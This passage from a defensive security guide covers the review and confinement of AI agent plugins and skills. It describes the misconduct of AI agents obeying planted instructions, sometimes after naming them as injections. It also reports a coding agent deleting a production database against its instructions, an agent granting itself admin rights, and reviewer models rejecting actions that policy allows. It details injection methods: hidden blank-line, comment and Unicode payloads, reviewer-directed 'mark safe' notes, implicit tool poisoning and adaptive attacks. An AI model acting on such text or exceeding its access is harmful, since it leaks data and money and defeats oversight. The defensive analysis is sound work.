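4. Show the reviewer the exact lines that caused the flag, the supplier's declaration and the surrounding project. Ask whether the plugin's stated purpose requires what those lines do.
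5. List packages with no serious findings, but keep a record of the detector's version and verdict. Scan them again when the detector improves.

A single alarm from VirusTotal is too weak for the first step. In MalSkillBench, VirusTotal flagged only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills, but those skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which probably made its false-alarm rate look too low. Koc and colleagues found that it had flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean. Even ClawHub's own rules, which raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%, by the same statistical rule that applies to clean test runs. At that rate, they would wrongly block more than 400 skills across the whole hub.

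Human review is manageable if the hub starts early. Reviewing the 5,481 flags in the calculation at 15 minutes each would take one person about nine months. But a hub that receives 500 new skills a day would get only about 32 flags a day, or eight hours' work.

Measuring how many malicious skills the detector misses is harder. In the calculation, the detector passes about 79,650 skills, of which roughly 10 are malicious. A reviewer who read passed skills at random would have to read about 8,000 to expect to find one. Random samples are still useful for finding risky or badly described skills, but they are little help in measuring rare attacks.

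The hub can learn more by planting malicious skills in a private copy of its review system, where no user can install them. The planted skills should be new to the detector's developers and include attacks in code, in instructions and in both. The hub should report results separately for each kind, since a detector can have a good average and still miss most attacks in instructions. If the hub plants 100 skills of one kind and the system catches them all, the true miss rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 3%.

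Planted skills test only the attacks someone thought of. Each time a user or researcher reports a malicious skill already on the hub, the staff should find out whether the detector missed it, graded it too low, or flagged it correctly but a person let it through. They can then add the case to the next round of planted tests.

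## Testing instructions that the model will follow

A detector can flag a suspicious sentence in a skill but cannot show what an agent will do after reading it. Unlike an SDK, a plugin can do harm through its wording alone, and whether it does depends on the model, the user's request and the other plugins installed. A reviewer therefore has to run the plugin with the model that will use it.

### How a plugin's wording can do harm

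Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into the information a tool server supplies about its tools, usually their descriptions. A supplier can do much the same with a skill's description or instructions.

The simplest method is a misleading description. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) point out in *Agent Skill Security* that an agent chooses a skill by its description, before it has seen how the skill behaves. A supplier can claim that a tool works entirely on the user's computer when it sends files elsewhere, or understate the permissions it needs.

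A harmful step can also look like routine office work. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for making presentations whose design tips include an instruction to upload every edited file to a central backup server. The upload is sensible if the company runs the server and theft if a stranger does, and a reviewer can't tell from the file alone who runs it.

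Some suppliers hide the instruction from people but not from the model. A person approving a tool usually sees a formatted page, while the model receives the raw text, including any characters the page does not display. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* calls this an "approval-view fidelity gap" (2026).

One plugin's text can also change how the agent uses another plugin. A calculator's description, for example, can add a condition for using the mail tool. In implicit tool poisoning, the agent never calls the poisoned tool. A reviewer who checked only the calculator's calls would find nothing, because the agent does the damage with the trusted mail tool. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automated the writing of such descriptions and tested them on 12 agents. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that the attack's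 success rate reached 84.2%.

Finally, a supplier can write a description to make the model prefer its tool. Badhe and Tiwari list invented ratings and certificates, descriptions stuffed with likely search words, and many near-identical copies of one skill. The motive may be purely commercial, but the supplier whose tool the agent picks also receives the data sent with the call.

### What VirusTotal found hidden in skills

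VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal's scanning service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them (18.5%) as malicious. That is a poor estimate of the share in hubs, because people have more reason to submit files they already suspect. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language.

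Most of the malicious skills hid nothing. Anyone who read the files could see the harmful instruction or code, although its author may have made it look routine. Only 90 skills (1.4%) concealed it:

| Technique | Skills | What a person sees | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 56 | A file that seems to end early | An instruction after 78 to 825 blank lines |
| HTML comments | 28 | Nothing, on a web page or in a preview | The full comment, in the raw file |
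| Invisible Unicode characters | 6 | An empty line or ordinary text | Encoded text, or words with invisible characters between them |

One of the skills with blank lines looks up World Health Organization statistics. After a gap of 733 lines, it contains an instruction to report a false figure for malaria in Nigeria. No file or password leaves the computer, so a test for theft alone would miss it. Another skill, for sending sales emails, has the agent copy every message to an outside address. A third is a checklist for security reviews with a hidden command to download and run a program.

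VirusTotal counted a skill only if its hidden part contained the instruction that VirusTotal's automated analysis had flagged as malicious. A long gap or an ordinary comment was not enough. The analysis may have missed other hidden instructions, so the counts are minimums.

All three techniques are easy to check for. VirusTotal advises reviewers to read the raw file to its last line. Before scanning, a hub should collapse runs of blank lines, remove zero-width characters, and decode or reject Unicode tag characters, which are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters. One skill had 79 zero-width spaces scattered through a single paragraph, enough to defeat a rule that searches for a particular phrase. Some languages and emoji need zero-width characters, so their presence alone doesn't prove an attack.

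An attack written in invisible Unicode failed in all 209 of Shaikh and Montaruli's trials, but those trials repeated one scenario across models and agent software. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes adding invisible instructions to a genuine OpenAI skill, and names Gemini, Claude and Grok as models known to interpret such text. A reviewer should treat concealed instructions as grounds for rejection even if the agent ignored them in testing.

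### How often agents follow malicious text

Schmotz and colleagues built the Skill-Inject benchmark by planting 71 instructions in 23 skills and pairing them with tasks, which gave 202 cases. Thirty of the instructions are plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files, or encrypting them and sending the password to an attacker. The other 41, like the backup instruction, could be legitimate in some companies. The researchers ran each model in its maker's own coding agent (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI).

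The table shows how often agents carried out the plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers placed each instruction at five points in the skill and counted it as carried out if the agent obeyed at least once.

| Model | Single run | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
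| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The columns use different sets of instructions and different judging models, so comparisons between them are only rough. But an attacker can choose where to put an instruction, so a test that covers only one position will tend to understate the danger. Changing the user's task made no statistically significant difference.

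Agents followed the ambiguous instructions more often, from 41.0% of the time with Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash. Obeying a backup instruction is not clearly a mistake when nobody has told the agent which servers the company trusts, so the researchers repeated the test with a written policy that forbade the action. Agents generally followed the instructions less often under the policy, but they still broke it, and it made little difference to one of the GPT-5.1 models.

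Agents carried out 71.8% of the ambiguous attacks when the harmful step was in a script, compared with 53.8% when it was in the text instructions. The script attacks often succeeded because the agent ran the script without looking at it.

The models in Skill-Inject date from 2025 or before. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, including several newer ones, in 45 attack scenarios, each with different poisoned text from a malicious tool server. They ran each model through each scenario in 12 setups, 11 using frameworks (software kits for building agents) and one using only OpenAI's programming interface. The agent could read and write files and make web requests, and the researchers had planted a secret in its folder. They recorded every tool call, and their own web server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address.

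Of 9,215 trials that gave a result, 2,113 (22.9%) succeeded. Ten of the models show the range:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

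The cases counted as "succeeded" differ in severity. In 255 of the 2,113 cases, the secret reached the attacker's server, and in another 487 the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In most of the remaining 1,371, the agent passed the attacker's address to a fake tool that made no connection. The agent obeyed in these cases too, so the 22.9% overstates how often secrets were stolen.

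Fable 5's 0.4% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers excluded as errors some trials that its provider's content filter blocked before the model produced anything. If all of these trials counted as successful attacks, the rate would be 13.5%. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since a blocked request leaks nothing, but a filter that stops the agent from working is also a fault.

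### Why results don't carry over to another setup

Upgrading a model can make a plugin safer or more dangerous. Anthropic's newer models resisted tool poisoning much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Attacks often succeeded even more frequently against the previous generation of models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found that GPT-4o followed 98% of poisoned descriptions that led to harmful commands.

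Which model is more vulnerable can change with the wording of the attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools to agents. With one type of wording, GPT-5.4 called a malicious tool 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62%. With another, GPT-5.4 called it 35% of the time and Gemini 72%. Attacks that exploited how WebMCP registers tools, instead of relying on wording, worked nearly every time on both old and new models.

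The attack rate also depends on the host. Averaged over all models, nine of the 12 setups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had almost the same attack rate, between 23.4% and 26.1%. But for Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. The framework Pydantic AI did better than average because it refuses two tools with the same name, which happened to stop some of the attacks. None of the 12 setups checked the content of tool descriptions. The researchers filed five reports about this with four vendors, and the vendors rejected all five, so a deployer can't assume that somebody upstream has dealt with the problem.

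Language can also change the result. Attacks that combined Chinese or German text with a claim that the action was a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. An office whose staff work in several languages should test in all of them.

Other installed plugins are harder to account for, because harmful behaviour may require two plugins acting together. One skill might collect customer records into a summary, and another might publish summaries to a shared page. Each could pass review on its own. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), an AI-written digest of the paper *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, describes harm split among skills in this way on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. A digest is weak evidence for how well the attacks work, but the mechanism requires only a shared context and shared files.

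### Running the test

Suppose the payroll office is ready to test expense-check, the plugin that reads emailed receipts, converts currencies and drafts replies. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Copy the real agent's setup, with the same model, host, standing instructions and permissions, but connect it only to dummy accounts. Write down the exact model version. Eight of the 18 model names in Shaikh and Montaruli's study had no date attached, so the same name could later refer to an updated model.
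2. Run ordinary tasks without the plugin, then with it. Compare which tools the agent calls and what it sends.
3. Run adversarial tasks. Put an instruction inside a receipt, ask the agent to delete all mail, and leave made-up bank details nearby. Vary the language, the date and the size of the claims.
4. Run the tasks with only the mail plugin that expense-check needs, then with the calendar plugin that most staff use, then with the office's full set.
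5. Repeat every task several times. Start some runs in a new session, after the agent has already used the plugin.
6. Record the tool calls, the data sent, and any changes to files or to the agent's saved memory.
7. Repeat the whole test when the model changes, and when the host or the usual set of plugins does.

The record of one run might look like this:

```
Run 118
Model:              exact version, as recorded at setup
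Plugins:            expense-check, mail, calendar
Task:               draft a reply about receipt 14
Skill file opened:  yes
Tool calls:         read message 14; convert 42.50 EUR; save draft
Data sent out:      amount, currency and date, to rates.example.com
Dummy secrets sent: none
Memory changed:     no
```

Without the line about the skill file, a clean result may mean very little. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested agents on 879 attacks and concluded that they appeared safe largely because they never opened the file with the malicious text. If the agent opened the relevant file in only 40 of 300 clean runs, only those 40 results are useful to the office.

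Testers should judge the agent by its tool calls, not by what it writes. In 4 of the 10 trials where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A correct answer to the user doesn't mean the agent resisted the attack. In *When the Manual Lies*, GPT-4o completed 99% of the users' tasks and followed 98% of the attacks in the same group of tests.

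Testing in a new session matters because a plugin can prepare an attack on one day and complete it on another. In *SkillHarm*, separating the two steps made agents less likely to refuse. VirusTotal also found skills with instructions for the agent to write to its permanent memory, where the text could keep influencing the agent after someone removed the skill.

An office can't test every combination of plugins, since twenty plugins form 190 pairs, plus all the larger groups. It makes more sense to test the sets that staff use, and to add any pair in which one plugin can read sensitive data and the other can send data out. A program can search all the records for dummy secrets and undeclared destinations, so people need to read only the runs with something unexpected.

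### How much a clean result proves

With 20 tasks, three sets of plugins and five repetitions, the payroll office would have 300 runs. If none of them leaks anything, dividing three by the number of runs gives an upper limit of 1% on the leak rate.

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

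```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, a clean set of 300 would be unusual, though not impossible. Fewer runs support a much weaker claim:

| Independent runs, all clean | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The office's runs are not fully independent, because it repeated each task five times in each setup. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole study twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases. If each verdict had been an independent draw at the overall success rate, only about 65% would have matched. Repeating a task is still worthwhile, since 6.5% of verdicts changed, but it adds less information than testing a new one. In the worst case, repeats always agree, so the office has only 60 distinct results and the limit rises to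 about 5%. The office would learn more from running 100 tasks once in each setup than from running 20 tasks five times.

The office can reasonably treat the test tasks as typical of its real work if the danger is an honest supplier's careless wording, but a deliberate attacker can choose the conditions that make the plugin misbehave. Suppose a skill sends out bank details only when a folder holds more than 200 employee records, and the test folder holds 12. The office could run the test 3,000 times without a failure and put the failure rate below 0.1%, yet the skill could leak bank details every time it runs on the real payroll folder.

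Attackers can also test their instructions and revise them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes an attack called POISE, in which one agent repeatedly rewrites a skill based on how the victim agent responded to the last version. Against GPT-5.2 in Codex, POISE had an 89% success rate on a set of 25 Skill-Inject tasks. GPT-5.2 had followed only 18.3% of Skill-Inject's plainly harmful instructions as originally written. The two figures cover different sets of cases, but they suggest that resistance to a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts.

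Clean runs can therefore support the conclusion that this model did not leak the dummy data on tasks like these, but not that the plugin is safe. If an instruction depends on a date, a company name or the contents of a folder, the reviewer should recreate that condition and test it separately. The test also covers only text present at the time, not instructions the plugin later fetches from a website.

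### Using a model as the reviewer

People cannot read every skill, and Google Cloud says the new risk lies in "the semantics of intent" as well as in code. A model can compare an instruction with the plugin's stated purpose and flag, for example, a presentation skill that tells the agent to upload files. *SkillSecurer* cites a benchmark in which scanners without a model caught 21% to 35% of attacks in instructions, while those with a model caught up to 98%.

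VirusTotal has used a model in this way since February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash reads the whole skill package, including its scripts, and summarises what the skill does from a security perspective, regardless of what the supplier claims (VirusTotal, 2026). The summary gives a human reviewer something to check, unlike a bare verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

Models are also useful for a first check of unfamiliar skills. When Schmotz and colleagues asked several models to screen skills, the models approved between 88% and 99% of the unaltered ones and rejected most of those with planted instructions. But most of the models kept rejecting a skill for a risky action, such as uploading files, even when the company's policy expressly allowed that action.

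A more serious weakness is that the reviewing model reads the attacker's text. One skill in VirusTotal's collection is described as a tool for checking an agent's memory for hidden characters. It contains a hidden instruction and ends with a note to automated reviewers, claiming that the skill has passed an audit and telling them to mark it safe. A weak reviewer might treat the note as evidence or even as a command.

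Attackers can also try to make the model refuse to review the file. ESET, a security company, found a malicious script with a request about building a nuclear weapon in a comment, which did not affect how the script ran. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), the request was apparently meant to trigger the reviewing model's safety rules so that it would not examine the rest of the script. Nobody has publicly identified a product that this defeated, but if the model did refuse, a hub that treated "no warning" as a pass would let the script through. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, treats such tricks as part of a wider effort by malware authors to defeat AI analysis.

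Some attacks get past a model-based reviewer without having to persuade the model. The security company Trail of Bits bypassed two such reviewers, OpenClaw's (which used GPT-5.5 by default) and VirusTotal's, at the first attempt by padding a malicious file with a very long run of blank lines. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's scanner cut the file short before the malicious part, so even a perfect model would have missed it.

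A hub can reduce these risks without giving up the model's ability to read prose:

- Clean the text first, and confirm that the model received every file in full.
- Give the reviewing model no tools, passwords or access to other submissions, so that an injected instruction can do no more than corrupt one review.
- Ask it to quote each instruction that sends data, runs code or changes another plugin's behaviour, and to explain why the plugin needs it. A person or a separate program can check the quotations against the file.
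- Hold the plugin for human review if the model refuses, fails or gives an incomplete answer.
- Treat text addressed to reviewers as a warning sign. A skill that teaches security may quote such text as an example, but an ordinary skill has no use for it.

Hubs should test the reviewing model as well as the plugins. They can give it a malicious skill that it normally rejects, add a note vouching for the skill, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the supplier's text can decide the outcome, and the hub should not let that model approve anything without human review.

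## Limiting what a plugin can reach

Even after hundreds of clean test runs, a plugin may misbehave later. A deployer can limit the damage by giving each program only the access its task requires, a rule known as the principle of least privilege. Phones apply this principle to apps, but Google's attempt to extend it to the SDKs inside apps failed.

### Google's SDK Runtime

Phone permissions protect the user's data from an app as a whole. If a user refuses to let a torch app read their contacts, Android also stops the SDKs inside the app from reading them. But permissions don't separate an app from its SDKs, so the SDKs get whatever access the user grants the app.

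Google designed SDK Runtime to run advertising SDKs in a separate process, meaning a running program with its own memory:

1. The app's developer listed the SDKs in the app's manifest, and Android would load no others into the Runtime.
2. Android started the Runtime with separate memory and storage, so an SDK could not read the app's data directly.
3. The app and the SDK exchanged requests through a defined interface. The SDK could still draw an advert in a space on the app's screen.
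4. The SDK had a short, fixed list of permissions, whatever the user had granted the app. It could use the internet, check the state of the network and phone, and call Google's advertising functions. It could read the phone's advertising ID only if the app could.

Location was not on the list, so BidMachine's SDK could not have read the phone's location itself if it had run this way. An app's developer could still have passed it the coordinates. Google also planned to let SDKs run only the code in their own package, which would have stopped them from running code downloaded later.

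The design had drawbacks. Suppliers had to adapt their SDKs and give up native code, which some of them used for databases. The Runtime didn't suit SDKs that exchange data with the app constantly, and Google expected some cheap phones to lack the resources for it. If the Runtime crashed, adverts could freeze, and on Android 14 the whole app could close. SDKs that suppliers had not adapted stayed in the app's process with all of its access.

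Google released test versions of SDK Runtime in 2022 and a beta for public devices in January 2023, according to its release notes, and built it into Android 14. On 17 October 2025, Google vice-president Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire it along with nine other advertising technologies. Chavez cited low adoption and industry feedback on the technologies' expected value, but gave no figures and no reason specific to SDK Runtime. Google's developer reference, *android.app.sdksandbox* (Android Developers), now describes the sandbox as "no longer supported".

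Adoption may have been low partly because advertising companies had little commercial reason to rebuild their SDKs to receive less data. If isolation is optional, the suppliers whose code most needs it may be the least likely to choose it. Agent makers can avoid this problem by isolating every plugin by default.

### What each boundary stops

Plugins run in three main places, and each offers a different kind of protection:

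| Where the code runs | What the boundary stops | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Skill script, run by the agent | Nothing, unless the host adds a sandbox | Every file, login and network address that the agent can use |
| Local tool server, in its own process | Direct access to the agent's memory, and so to the rest of the conversation | The files and logins of the user who started it |
| Remote tool server, on the supplier's machines | Reading the user's disk or running programs on the user's computer | Everything the agent sends, and any account access the user grants |

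A skill's written instructions have no process of their own, so none of these boundaries applies to them.

The first row is the most dangerous. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that was presented as a GIF maker but could silently download and run ransomware. Once a user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

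A sandbox helps, but it may not cover the whole plugin. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, including the scripts that Claude runs through them, but Anthropic warns that tool servers and hooks still run directly on the user's computer. To confine those as well, a deployer has to put the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, or use Anthropic's experimental sandbox runtime. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork similarly runs shell commands in a virtual machine but runs plugins' local tool servers on the device itself. A deployer told that a plugin is "sandboxed" should therefore ask which parts of it the sandbox covers.

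A sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits an agent could send out the user's access keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The agent's own settings need particular protection because a sandboxed session that can change them can add a hook or tool server that will run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

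### How a plugin borrows the agent's access

Running a plugin in a separate process limits what its code can do, but the plugin can still send the agent instructions to act for it. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested an attack using a tool server whose only function was to tell the time. Its tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker's address when using a separate wallet tool. The time server didn't need access to the wallet because the agent already had it.

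Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. With SDK Runtime, an app's developer decided in advance which requests the app would accept from an SDK. An agent has no such fixed list, because it is meant to act on requests in ordinary language. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that anyone who manipulates an agent gains the combined permissions of all its loaded tools. To judge the most harm a plugin could do, a reviewer must therefore look at everything the agent can reach.

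The model can also carry private data from one tool to another when nobody is attacking it. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks with eight harmless tool servers. They planted fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then checked whether the agents copied them elsewhere. Some tasks, such as moving a whole project, required this copying, so the main measure excluded them. In the other tasks, such as writing a report, the five models copied secrets unnecessarily in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

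With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on where the data came from and where it went, and most of the problems involved data from a web browser. The results show that a model with permission to read a secret may put it somewhere that another plugin can read. They don't measure how often secrets would reach an outsider, because many of the copies stayed on the same computer.

More detailed instructions reduced unnecessary copying to 0.3% in the best case, with 80.5% of tasks still completed. But the results varied between models, and general reminders to be careful had little effect. A deployer therefore needs limits that hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

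### AgentBound: permissions for tool servers

AgentBound is a research system that brings Android-style permissions to MCP servers and enforces them:

1. Each server comes with a manifest of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network.
2. When the server first runs, the user makes these specific, for example by choosing one folder, read-only, and one web address.
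3. AgentBound starts the server in a container that has no access by default, and opens only what the user approved.
4. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest does not list, AgentBound stops the run.

Suppliers don't have to change their servers' code, which avoids one of SDK Runtime's problems. Each server still needs a manifest, so the researchers had language models write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed the network, 80% needed environment variables (settings that often contain access keys), and 74% needed to read files. Because so many servers request the same general capabilities, most of the protection comes from the specific choices in step 2.

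The researchers report that 80.9% of the generated manifests were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 clear verdicts. They asked the developers of 96 servers, of whom 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, and the rest gave no clear answer. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 manifests exactly matched human-written ones. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would be more likely to stop a server from working than to give it too much access.

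Bühler and colleagues also tried AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. It stopped eight completely and one in part. For example, when a map server secretly switched to an attacker's address, the container blocked that address. AgentBound did not stop the time server, whose attack used the wallet tool's legitimate access. It also failed against a server that let an attacker insert commands into its database queries, because the server needed database access to work. The researchers checked the manifests themselves, so the results reflect careful approval.

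AgentBound added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation. The main burden is the time people spend choosing which folders and addresses to allow. AgentBound also can't confine a remote tool server, because the deployer does not control the supplier's machines.

### Five limits for a deployer to set

AgentBound covers files and network connections, but a deployer also has to limit the accounts that the agent uses:

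- Give the agent its own account with only the permissions its task needs. Check any permissions that the agent sets up itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check blocked it.
- Use credentials that expire quickly, and keep the permanent ones out of the agent's reach. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate program holds the user's GitHub token and issues the agent narrower credentials. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox they never enter. An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but not what they can do in the first minute.
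- List the network addresses that the agent may contact, and block the rest. An approved address can still be a way out. If an agent can upload to a file-sharing site, it can upload to an attacker's account there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network routes led Anthropic to revise its designs.
- Open only the folders that the task needs, read-only where possible. Let the agent work on copies if a mistake in the originals would be costly.
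- Require a person's confirmation before the agent pays money, deletes records or writes to outsiders. Show the exact amount and recipient from the tool call, because the model's summary of the call could be wrong.

The host or the company that runs the account has to enforce these limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, despite instructions prohibiting destructive operations.

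### An invented example: the invoice plugin

Suppose a company wants a plugin called invoice-match, which compares emailed invoices with purchase orders and prepares payments. The company has €400,000 in its bank account and 60,000 messages in its finance mailbox. The plugin, the company and the figures are invented.

| Access | What the plugin requests | Largest loss | What it needs | Largest loss |
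|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send and delete in the whole mailbox | 60,000 messages copied or deleted; false messages sent in the company's name | Read the "Invoices" folder | 900 invoices copied |
| Accounts system | Read and change everything | All records copied or altered, including suppliers' bank details | Read open orders; add draft entries | 200 orders copied; false drafts to clear up |
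| Bank | Make any payment | €400,000 | Prepare payments to existing suppliers, up to €20,000 a day, for a person to release | €20,000 a day, if that person doesn't check |
| Files | The user's home folder | Every file copied or deleted | None | None |
| Network | Any address | Any of this data sent to anyone | The mail, accounts and bank services | Data leaked only through those services |

Because the plugin can't change suppliers' bank details, an attacker can't use it to redirect a payment by editing a supplier's record. If false payments still got through and went unnoticed for three days, the daily limit would cap the company's loss at €60,000 instead of its whole balance. The bank must enforce this limit, because an instruction to the model would not guarantee it.

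The smaller losses apply only if the agent has no other access. If the same agent also has a general mail plugin that can read the whole mailbox and send mail, an instruction in invoice-match, or one hidden in an invoice, could get the agent to use that plugin. The company should run a separate agent for invoices, with only the access in the "What it needs" column. Even then, a false invoice for a believable amount could reach the list of payments, so the person who releases payments still has to compare each one with its order.

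There may be more than one minimal set of permissions. A plugin that needs a company's invoices could read them from the mailbox or from a shared folder where staff save them. Neither permission includes the other, so the safer choice depends on what else the mailbox and the folder contain. A general rating such as "medium access" would not show which is safer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that Microsoft's scale gave the same level to one set of permissions that reached 11 endpoints (points where a program can request an operation) and another that reached 355.

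### Approval fatigue

Confirmation protects the company only if people read what they are confirming. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

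The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But they also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that adding prompts can make each one less effective.

One solution is to have a model check most actions. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that it showed the testers. Li, Khabra and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 calls in which the agent went beyond what the user had previously approved. Auto mode stopped only 6 of them. The two tests measured different things. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and most of the 291 calls were ordinary actions in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder that belonged to another project.

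"Always Allow" stopped none of the 291 calls because it approves every later call to a tool, whatever the inputs. The researchers' own system, ConLeash, lets users approve something narrower, such as searches within one folder, and asks again if the agent goes outside it. ConLeash caught 278 of the calls, but a high score is unsurprising because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to label them.

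More usefully, ConLeash changed how people gave permission. The 16 participants in a study chose a reusable but limited approval in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the usual "Always Allow". However, the system assumes that tool servers are not malicious. Its model also took 4.69 seconds to classify each call, although storing earlier results could reduce the delay.

Companies can also ask users fewer and better questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some plan rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans. The invoice agent could present one list each afternoon with every supplier, amount and order number, instead of asking about each step of each payment.

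### When limits block useful work

Strict limits also stop legitimate work. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two rules that prevented an agent from sending out sensitive data it had read. Both also blocked an unrelated note the agent tried to send afterwards and a legitimate copy to a private location. The rules added less than 10 milliseconds to a short file-copying task, so blocking legitimate work was a much greater drawback than delay.

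Setting limits also takes continuing effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. If configuration takes too long, users may turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging access controls by the actions they wrongly refuse and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. The company could run invoice-match on copies of last month's invoices with the narrow permissions and record every refusal. If the plugin can't read an order because it closed early, the company can add read access to recently closed orders without opening the whole accounts system.

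## Controlling changes after approval

A reviewer approves a plugin as it is on one day, but an agent may use it for months afterward. In that time the supplier, or someone who takes over the supplier's project, can publish a new version, rewrite a web page that the plugin has the agent read, or change the software on a remote tool server. App stores have rules against changing an app after review but have trouble enforcing them when the change happens on a server.

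### Rules on downloaded code

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 requires apps to be self-contained and bars them from downloading, installing or running code that adds or changes features. Apps that teach programming may download code in limited circumstances, if they use it for nothing else and let users see and edit all of it. Since developers are responsible for the SDKs in their apps, an SDK that downloads new functions makes the whole app violate the guideline.

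Apple's rule for the Mac App Store is broader. Mac apps may not download "additional code, or resources" that add functions or significantly change the app from what Apple's reviewers saw. Resources can include text and images, so the rule can apply to a download that contains no code.

Under Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy, an app from Google Play may update itself only through Google Play, and neither the app nor its SDKs may download executable code from anywhere else. Google introduced the ban on self-updating after Facebook updated its Android app outside the store, according to *Google Banning Devs From Updating Outside Google Play* in Tom's Guide.

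Google makes a partial exception for code that has only indirect access to Android's functions, such as the JavaScript in a web page that an app displays. An app or SDK may load such code while it runs, as long as this does not allow breaches of Google's other policies. Without the exception, developers would need a new release for every change to a web page. But the exception also means that some of an app's behaviour may not exist yet when Google reviews the app. The SpinOk SDK got part of its behaviour from web pages this way.

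### Apps that change after approval

Bait-and-switch apps appear harmless during review and change what they do after approval. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 of them for financial fraud and rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. Apple therefore catches some concealment before approval, but it catches many bait-and-switch apps only afterwards. The two figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the first covers only fraud and the second covers hidden features of any kind.

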